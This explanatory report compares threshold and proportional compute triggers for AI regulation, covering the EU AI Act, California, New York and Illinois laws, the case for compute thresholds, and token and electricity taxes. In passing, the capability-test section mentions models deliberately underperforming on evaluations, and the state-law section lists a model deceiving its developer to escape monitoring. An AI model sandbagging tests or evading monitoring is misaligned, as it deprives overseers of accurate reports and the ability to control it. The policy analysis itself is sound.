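# Threshold versus linear triggers for AI compute reporting and oversight

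## Compute-based obligations and the forms a trigger can take

A compute-based obligation is a legal duty that applies to an AI developer because of how much computing power it has used or controls. The developer may have to tell a government that a model exists, test the model and let outsiders check the tests, or pay a charge. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules of this kind. All four measure computing by the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. They also all set a threshold, so the full duty applies to a developer just above it and none of the duty applies to one just below. The alternative is a duty or charge that grows with the amount of computing.

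Laws use computing power as a trigger mainly because a developer knows the figure early. A model's capability becomes clear only after somebody has built and tested it, and any harm comes later still, but a developer can estimate compute before training because it has to book the chips well in advance. EU legislators gave this reason in a recital to the AI Act (2024), and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely on it when they tell companies to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. The Commission also finds training compute convenient because it combines the size of a model and the amount of data into one number that a company can work out fairly easily. It concedes that the number is an imperfect proxy for capability and may change its approach later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*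 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, similarly calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools" and points out that a legislature could count users instead of computing operations.

### Three quantities that go by the name of compute

"Computing power" can mean three things in a legal text. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, which stays fixed unless the model is trained further. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. It is measured over a period, such as a day or a year, because it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Computing capacity is how much the hardware could do, whether or not it is in use, and is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), chips or megawatts.

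Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Running a finished model involves only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

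The European Commission gives the training formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so engineers count only the active parameters. Both formulas leave out some extra computation that models do on very long inputs.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens.

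A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware use. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. Capacity becomes training compute only when somebody uses it on one model for some length of time.

A hypothetical developer trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer uses 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second (the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100), and achieves half of that peak, the run lasts 84 days. The cluster's capacity is about 10^19 FLOP/s both during the run and after it ends.

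The developer then puts the model on sale, and customers run 10^15 tokens a year through it. That takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^15 = 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, about 22 times the training compute. At the same efficiency, it would keep some 51,000 of the same chips running around the clock. The ratio of 22 depends on the assumed volume, and a model that few people use might never reach it. But because the parameter count cancels out, serving compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Here that means 45 trillion tokens, or a little over sixteen days of service.

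### Threshold, linear and graduated triggers

A trigger is the part of a rule that determines who has a duty and how large it is. Under a threshold trigger, the duty applies in full above a set amount of compute and not at all below it. Under a linear trigger, the duty or charge grows in proportion to compute. A graduated trigger lies between the two. It may have several steps or a rate that rises with compute, as an income tax does.

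The table below shows what a developer would owe at five sizes. The sums are invented, and the obligations are expressed in money to make them easy to compare.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold: $5m above 10^25 | Linear: $1m per 10^25 | Graduated, in steps: $2m above 10^25, $20m above 10^26 | Graduated, rising rate: first 10^25 free, then $1m per 10^25, then $2m per 10^25 beyond 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
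| 1 × 10^24 | 0 | $0.1m | 0 | 0 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 0 | $0.9m | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | $5m | $1.1m | $2m | $0.1m |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (the invented developer) | $5m | $3.6m | $2m | $2.6m |
| 3.6 × 10^26 | $5m | $36m | $20m | $61m |

Compute rises by about a fifth between the second row and the third. Under the threshold, the bill goes from nothing to $5 million, while under the linear rule it rises by $200,000. Economists use the term "notch" for a point at which one more unit makes the total burden jump. The threshold has one notch and the stepped schedule has two. The rising rate has none, even though it also exempts small developers completely, so a legislature can spare small firms without a notch. The threshold is by far the lightest rule for the largest developer, in the last row, which has ten times the compute of the invented developer but owes the same $5 million.

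The shape of the schedule may matter less than the quantity it applies to. At $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical developer would owe a one-time charge of $3.6 million on training compute, or $80 million a year on inference compute. A charge on capacity would need a different unit, dollars per chip or per FLOP/s, and the developer would owe it even on idle machines. Calling a proposal "linear" therefore leaves most of it undefined unless the quantity is also specified.

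The meaning of "linear" also depends on the kind of duty. Payments are the simple case, since money can be divided finely enough to make a price per FLOP fully linear.

Reporting duties are hard to scale in proportion to compute. A company either files an incident report or does not, and the work of describing a model's risks depends only loosely on how many operations went into the model. A regulator can vary how often a company reports and in how much detail. Alternatively, it could require every developer to report its compute, as households report a meter reading. The reported figure would grow with use, but every developer would have the same duty to report, at nearly the same cost.

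Oversight, meaning testing, audit and inspection, can be made partly proportional to compute. A regulator could require testing hours in proportion to compute, or inspect at random so that a developer with twice the compute is twice as likely to be inspected. Each random inspection would still be done in full, but the average burden would rise linearly with compute up to the size at which inspection becomes certain. Half an audit, however, may give much less than half the assurance if the fault lies in the half that nobody examined.

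### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The enacted laws mostly impose reporting and oversight, with small payments attached. The three American states apply a revenue test as well as a compute threshold, with the compute threshold coming first. A rule that selects companies by revenue, research spending or a similar measure is called an entity-based trigger.

| Rule | Compute line | Second test | Main duties | Status |
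|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute; a presumption the provider can rebut | The Commission can designate other models under Annex XIII, where the criteria include business users and end-users | Notice within two weeks; model evaluation, risk mitigation, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; fines available since 2 August 2026 |
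| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500m | All above the line: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework, risk-assessment summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500m | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of administration | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
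| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500m | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (history) | 10^26 operations for models; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data; 10^20 FLOP/s for computing clusters | None | Reports to the federal government on training, security, test results and clusters | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

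Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it does. A company whose model crosses that threshold can argue in its notification that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European Commission puts the burden of evidence on the company, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not help the company's argument, because the Commission considers that a model with strong mitigations still poses systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) and treats mitigations as part of complying with the duties.

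The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, so the EU can correct for errors on either side of the threshold. *Recital 111* bases this decision on an overall assessment, using the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which range from benchmark results to the number of registered end-users. One criterion is the model's impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the EU presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Meeting that criterion does not automatically subject a model to the heavier duties.

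The European Commission also uses a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source releases. EU law therefore has a roughly graduated trigger, with two thresholds a hundredfold apart.

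The state laws are less flexible. In the California statute, of which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer cannot rebut this classification, and no official can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have nearly identical definitions. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill New York first passed combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, compute costs above $100 million, and the final version adopted California's definition instead. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on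 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In all three states, revenue determines how much a developer above the 10^26 threshold must do. A developer with modest revenue must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model (covering details such as intended uses, languages and restrictions), report critical safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Those incidents include a death caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must then also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and send the state a summary of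 any assessment of the risks from its own internal use, normally every three months. The Illinois General Assembly goes furthest by requiring a yearly audit by an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company.

New York and Illinois also make large developers pay, which is the closest any of the enacted laws comes to a compute charge. New York's law requires large frontier developers to cover the cost of administering it "in pro rata shares", and the bill that the Illinois Senate passed has similar wording. Neither text ties a developer's share to its compute. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

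The rules also differ in what compute they count. The three states count the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, except safety testing, failed experiments from which only the researchers learned something, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a company uses to teach a smaller one. It accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a company near the threshold that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

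In Europe, the threshold for companies that modify someone else's model is relative to the compute used to train the original. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers in their own right only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the hypothetical developer's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, the full threshold amount of compute, so on the plain wording, a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become one.

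At 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical developer's model is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but below the three American states' threshold of 10^26. If the developer offers the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25, which in practice means around the time it plans the run. The notification must give the compute figure to two significant digits. The developer has no obligations under the three states' statutes, however large its revenue, and would need to train the same model with another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach their threshold. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful".

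No federal equivalent is in force. The states took their number from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's. The order was also broader than anything that replaced it. It set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data such as DNA, and it required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. The cluster threshold measured capacity and applied however the owner used the machines. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since created a voluntary regime for frontier models without any compute figure, and Crowell & Moring report that it leaves the matter to the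 director of the National Security Agency.

It is less certain whether the state laws will last. The past year's attempts to override state AI laws came through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what these laws cover. One of its two sponsors has since called for a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

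### Inference compute in the existing rules

None of these regimes bases a duty on inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code do not address it. The paper did not cover the three state statutes, but their definitions count only operations in training and later modification.

Some provisions come close to measuring how much a model runs. The European Commission counts the forward passes that a company runs to generate synthetic training data, if the data are not public, including those for samples that the company discards. These passes are inference in the engineering sense, but they count because they help to make a model, and the same operations performed for a customer would not. The state laws require large developers to summarise the risks of internal use, but the duty depends on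 a developer's past training compute and revenue, not on the amount of internal use. Annex XIII counts users, which is closer to a measure of how much a model runs, but it counts a business that asks a few questions a week the same as one that runs thousands of automated agents overnight.

The invented developer's legal position therefore depends on the 3.6 × 10^25 operations it used for training, not on the 8 × 10^26 it performs every year afterwards. If demand grew tenfold with no further training, its status under all four laws would not change.

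## The case for thresholds

The fullest defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention, though they also call it a "very crude proxy for risk". They want regulators to use it mainly to decide which models to examine, and to base most restrictions on what the examination finds.

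### The properties of training compute

Heim and Koessler claim that training compute has six properties. The most important, and by their own account perhaps the most controversial, is that it tracks risk. Their argument links three correlations. Models trained with more compute have lower "loss", meaning they make smaller errors when predicting text, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if somebody misuses them or if they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and their ordinary failures matter more because more people rely on them. None of these correlations is perfect, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy.

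The other five properties are administrative. A developer can calculate its compute cheaply, and early enough to take precautions during training, such as better security against theft of the model. Outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model design. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and others, notes that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Evasion is difficult because a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model. Finally, compute is expensive, so a high figure usually indicates a developer with the means to comply.

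Much of the case rests on comparison with alternatives. The table gives Heim and Koessler's view of two that, in theory, track risk at least as well. "Effective compute" adjusts for better algorithms by estimating the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods.

| Property | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely, but imperfectly | As well as the performance measure behind it |
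| Easy to measure | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to evade | Fairly | No | Depends on the performance measure |
| Known before training | Yes, as an estimate | No | No |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Rises with the developer's means | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Capability tests have practical weaknesses. Testers have no agreed method, and they find it much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A company can choose favorable tests or train a model to do badly on the important ones, and a deceptive model might underperform without being told to. Heim and Koessler still prefer test results to compute for deciding what a developer must do about a model. They object to using tests to decide which models to examine, because somebody would have to build and test every model first.

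The defenders disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, and leave out fine-tuning. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and that counting it would require a new measurement whenever somebody adapted a model. The EU and the three American states do count it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, proposes that regulators could also count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. OpenAI had just released its o1 model, a sign that pre-training might matter less than before.

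The issue has become more pressing since then. Goemans (2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a system can gain capability without any change to the underlying model, by using more compute when it answers, working through better software tools, or accessing restricted assets such as biological data. Governing individual models becomes less effective as more progress comes from these sources. Heim and Koessler had expected in 2024 that the link between training compute and risk would weaken gradually, if at all, and had advised regulators to add other measures as it did.

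### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure such as training compute can justify only duties that are light and easy to reverse. Crossing a compute threshold is therefore enough reason to require a developer to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, but whether it must then restrict the model should depend mainly on the results. They accept some precautions at the threshold itself, such as stronger security, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. In their account, regulators impose these duties because a model might be dangerous and nobody yet knows whether it is.

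They also do not apply the compute filter to most of AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright infringement can occur with a model of any size, so neither needs a compute threshold. Negligence and criminal law do not need one either.

Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the site more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU example supports having a threshold, but it gives less support to basing one on training compute, because its threshold measures use.

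The existing laws fit the two-stage model unevenly. Heim and Koessler see the EU's rebuttable presumption as the exit that a filter needs, because a provider whose tests show that a model poses no systemic risk can stop carrying out the extra duties. The European Commission narrows this exit by refusing to count safeguards. The American state laws have no such exit, but they leave much of the second stage to the companies. In California, the compute figure determines which developers must have a procedure, but they largely write it themselves. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses risk thresholds and applies mitigations, and must review the framework at least once a year.

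### Missed models and needless examinations

A filter can fail by letting a dangerous model through unexamined or by sending a harmless one for examination. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and each thorough examination costs $1 million. These numbers are invented, as are the threshold's results below.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
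|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, examined | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Below the threshold, not examined | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Most of the examined models are harmless, but crossing the threshold triggers only a test, and testing the 12 harmless models costs $12 million. Flagging so many would be a serious fault if it triggered a ban. The whole programme costs $20 million, or $2.5 million for each dangerous model above the threshold. Examining the other 980 models as well would cost $980 million and reach two more dangerous ones, at $490 million each.

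The Transformer article accepts that testing every model might reveal some dangers that a compute filter would miss, but argues that this would not justify thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk. It limits this claim to what it calls anticipated risks, which are abilities that no model yet has but that larger ones may soon acquire, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. These abilities should appear first in the models with the most compute. If tests at one level find nothing, the regulator can raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The article recommends other rules for harms that small models already cause, such as non-consensual sexual images.

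Even at a price of $490 million, a regulator who expected each undetected model to do a billion dollars of damage, and who trusted the tests to prevent it, would pay for all 980 examinations. The defenders' choice is easier to justify if almost no models below the threshold are dangerous, or if those that are do less harm. Pistillo and colleagues took roughly this view in early 2025, judging a lower threshold unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. That judgement needs revisiting as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

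The dangerous models that a compute filter misses are also hard to detect. The regulator learns from its examinations how many of the 20 models above the threshold are dangerous, but nobody examines the 980 below it. Testing a random sample of them would give an estimate, but with only two dangerous models among the 980, the sample would have to be fairly large to have a good chance of including even one. Examinations can also miss dangerous models. If they detect three-quarters of the dangerous models they cover, the regulator finds six of the ten and misses four, two of which are above the threshold.

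Lowering the threshold misses fewer dangerous models but examines more harmless ones. Suppose a lower threshold covered 200 models, including nine of the dangerous ones. The regulator would need 180 more examinations to reach one more dangerous model. Heim and Koessler describe the same tradeoff. A threshold above the level of the most advanced models of the day covers the few models most likely to surprise people but may miss others, while one below that level gives a margin of safety but requires many needless examinations. They suggest that a regulator might lower the threshold by a factor of about ten, because developers may later find ways to improve models they have already trained.

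Some supporters of thresholds choose the opposite error. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risk that advanced AI will kill everyone. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The invented developer from the previous section, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be at 36 times the limit. MIRI set the limits this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. The other defenders acknowledge the same uncertainty but conclude that governments should test models. The two sides disagree about how bad it would be to miss a single dangerous model. MIRI's proposal also departs from Heim and Koessler's principle, because it bases the heaviest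 possible restriction, a ban, on compute, which is a crude measure.

### Legal certainty, early notice and revision

Compute appeals to Pistillo and colleagues partly because developers can use it to find out whether a law applies to them. If the law covered models with "dangerous capabilities", two competent testers might disagree about whether a model had them. The number of operations is harder to dispute, and a company that knows this number early can plan a training run with the legal consequences in mind. Some uncertainty remains because the industry has no standard method for measuring compute, and companies near a threshold may use creative accounting.

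In June 2026, the White House intervened in a model's release without a published trigger for oversight. It told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials were to approve access customer by customer. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomes the intervention but notes that the government had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. With a compute threshold, OpenAI could have known before training that the government would examine the model, but not what the model had to pass, since a threshold determines only which models the government examines. Yo Shavit defended compute thresholds that year, while Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI around July, argued against them.

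Compute could matter in court even where no statute mentions it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a judge in a negligence case might treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer could have foreseen the harm. If a company had promised security measures suited to its models' capabilities, compute could also help show what that promise required. In both examples compute is one factor among several, and more of it would strengthen the inference, which is closer to a sliding scale than to a threshold.

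The legal argument for thresholds depends on someone being able to change the number. Pistillo and colleagues warn that outdated definitions have made earlier technology rules useless or even counterproductive. They recommend that legislators let a regulator revise the threshold, as the EU's AI Act does and the American executive order did. In the United States, they argue, Congress would have to grant this power clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could also let the agency issue a new number first and take public comments afterwards. A fixed timetable for reviews also helps. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval to follow.

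Revising a threshold often removes some of the certainty that made a fixed number attractive. A developer planning a training run months ahead needs to know which threshold will apply when the run ends. A regulator could announce changes in advance, but it would then react more slowly.

### Small developers

Transformer argues that compute thresholds would burden start-ups less than direct tests of dangerous capabilities. Critics had called compute a poor guide to risk and wanted governments to measure those capabilities instead. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar doubt when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. According to the article, direct measurement would require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups could not pay for. The largest companies would then face less competition, a common complaint about regulation. Under a threshold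 that rises over time, only a handful of large developers would have to comply.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the compliance cost is fixed. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. If compliance cost $2 million for any model, it would add almost 3 percent to the cost of the larger run and 29 percent to the cost of the smaller one. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000 to train, and compliance would cost nearly three times that.

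These percentages overstate the burden relative to a developer's whole budget. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and all computing before the final pre-training run. At their rate, GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

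A fixed threshold also protects small developers less each year. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after seven years. As training gets cheaper, more models pass any given threshold. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and Pistillo and colleagues put the number at more than 200 by the time they wrote. Crowell & Moring report projections that about 30 models will exceed the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

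Sparing small firms is a good reason for an exemption, but the exemption need not depend on compute. A legislature can use revenue instead, as California already does for its heavier duties. Zvi writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the full licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending. Transformer objects that such measures are weaker indicators of a model's performance than compute is, and that many of them are available only after release. This objection is stronger against counting users than against revenue or spending, which a company knows before release. But revenue would miss a well-funded new laboratory that had trained a very large model and sold nothing. Compute covers that case, which is a reason to keep it as the first test even where revenue determines the rest.

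### Thresholds without a jump in risk

None of these defenders claims that risk jumps at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler say that some capabilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although this may partly result from tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. They do not claim to know how much compute produces such a change. The EU and the Biden administration chose thresholds that differed by a factor of ten. The EU's covered the leading models of 2024, while the American one was higher than any officially reported model had reached by July 2024.

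On this view, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is about as risky as one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law treats them differently because of the cost of examinations. If an examination costs about the same for any model, examining models below a certain size is not worthwhile, even when risk rises smoothly. This reasoning applies to duties that a developer cannot carry out in part, such as a notification or a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is a much weaker reason for a threshold on payments.

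## The case for obligations that grow with use

Many costs of AI depend much more on how much computing takes place than on the size of any one model. A data centre uses electricity for every operation, whether it is training a model or answering a customer's question. A company that replaces staff with AI agents uses computing for every hour the agents work. If such costs rise steadily with use, a charge per unit of computing matches them better than a fixed payment triggered at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Economists call a per-unit charge Pigouvian if its rate equals the harm that one more unit does to other people.

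Reducing harm is only one reason to charge for use. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) also consider taxes that compensate people AI makes worse off and taxes that pay for regulators. They recommend no single tax, and argue that the government should choose what to measure based on the tax's aim. A tax meant to change behaviour has to fall on something the payer can cut back, as close to the harm as possible. A tax that only has to fund oversight can use a rougher measure, such as the training compute of the largest models.

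| Payment | What it measures | Who pays, and when | Main aim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per FLOP | Operations performed | Whoever runs the computing, for each period | Revenue, or slower growth in computing | How valuable or dangerous the result is |
| Token tax | Customers' spending on tokens | The AI company, at the point of sale | Replacing lost taxes on wages | Training, internal use, and models that companies run for themselves |
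| Tax on data-centre purchases | Server time, or money spent on it | The firm that buys the computing, at purchase | The costs of electricity and water | Firms with their own data centres, unless their own use counts |
| Tax on electricity and water | Kilowatt-hours and gallons | The data-centre operator, on metered use | The costs of electricity and water | Nothing physical, but the bill goes to the operator and not the AI developer |
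| Tradable permits | Power used for inference | Large companies that run short of permits | Energy efficiency | Training, and companies below a size limit |

Faivre and Cen say that taxes also have practical advantages over new safety rules. Governments already have offices that collect and audit taxes, and a small firm that already files tax returns may not need a new compliance team. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

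### Tokens and operations

A token tax is a surcharge on the tokens an AI company sells. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes setting it as a percentage of the customer's bill. At 10 percent, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. Companies with revenue below a set amount would owe nothing.

Irwin and colleagues worry mainly about public finances. Governments raise more from taxes on labour than from any other source, and that income shrinks if AI does the work. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

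maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 (an invented value), the ceiling falls from 46 percent of GDP when α is 40 percent to 18 percent when α is 80 percent. A token tax would make up some of the difference. It would also be collected by the customer's country, so Greece or Argentina could raise money from it without having a large AI developer or the data centres that run the models.

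The tax requires counting tokens, and the AI company has a reason to report too few. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model check the count. It would first compare the reported count with its own logs, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. The first two stages are still unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would depend on the third, which companies resist because it exposes their trade secrets. The same content can also yield different numbers of tokens depending on the language and on how the software splits up the text, and many models produce hidden reasoning tokens that customers never see. A company that runs an open model on its own machines sells no tokens, and Irwin and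 colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

A charge per FLOP would avoid some of this work, and Irwin and colleagues concede that it may be easier to audit. They prefer tokens because a FLOP charge falls whenever a company makes its software more efficient. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer then halves the number of operations needed to produce them. The FLOP charge also halves, even though the customer gets the same website and the same human programmer loses the work.

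This argument works for a fixed amount per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the bill. If competition forces the developer to pass on its savings and halve its price, the tax per token halves too. That is a problem for a government that wants to replace lost taxes on wages, because it loses revenue each time AI gets cheaper. It suits a government that wants to reduce electricity use, because a tax that falls with efficiency gives developers a reason to economise.

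Another drawback of a fixed charge per token is that it is the same for a model with 4 billion parameters as for one with 400 billion, although the larger model performs about a hundred times as many operations per token. Customers would have less reason to choose a small model for a simple task. A charge per FLOP would preserve the difference in cost between the two models. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two charges, which would give governments easier audits from one and customer-based revenue from the other.

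A more serious difficulty is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This exemption avoids raising the cost of investment, but it also spares an employer that buys tokens to replace its staff, the situation that motivated the tax. Much of the revenue would come from people who use AI at home. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing companies' own use of AI instead, because that is the use that displaces workers. Such a tax would slightly raise the cost of replacing a person, but it would also raise the cost of tools that help employees do their jobs.

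### Computing, electricity and water

Neither version of the token tax covers the training of a new model. Faivre and Cen therefore consider a tax on purchases of data-centre computing, which covers both training and inference. A government could charge for each hour of server time or take a percentage of the price. They think a percentage may be more natural, since an hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one. But a large developer can avoid the tax by building its own data centre. The government could tax internal use as well, but it would need a charge per unit, because a company pays no price for using its own machines.

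A tax on data centres' electricity and water is simpler to administer, because utilities already meter both. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax covers training, inference and everything else done in the building, including work unrelated to AI. Regulators can also base charges on capacity instead of use. Ohio's utility regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted power for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This encourages companies to predict their needs more accurately, whereas a charge on use encourages them to use less electricity.

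A charge that grows with use can be small for each user. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, cite a proposal to tax data centres at $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, and estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion queries. OpenAI's tax would be about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year, which is less than two thousandths of a cent per query. That wouldn't lead anyone to ask a chatbot fewer questions, but an operator planning a new data centre might choose more efficient equipment. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would also fall on data centres that run on clean energy. A carbon tax would be a more precise way to cut emissions, but the source of the electricity matters less if the aim is to make data centres pay for strain on the local grid.

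### Tradable permits

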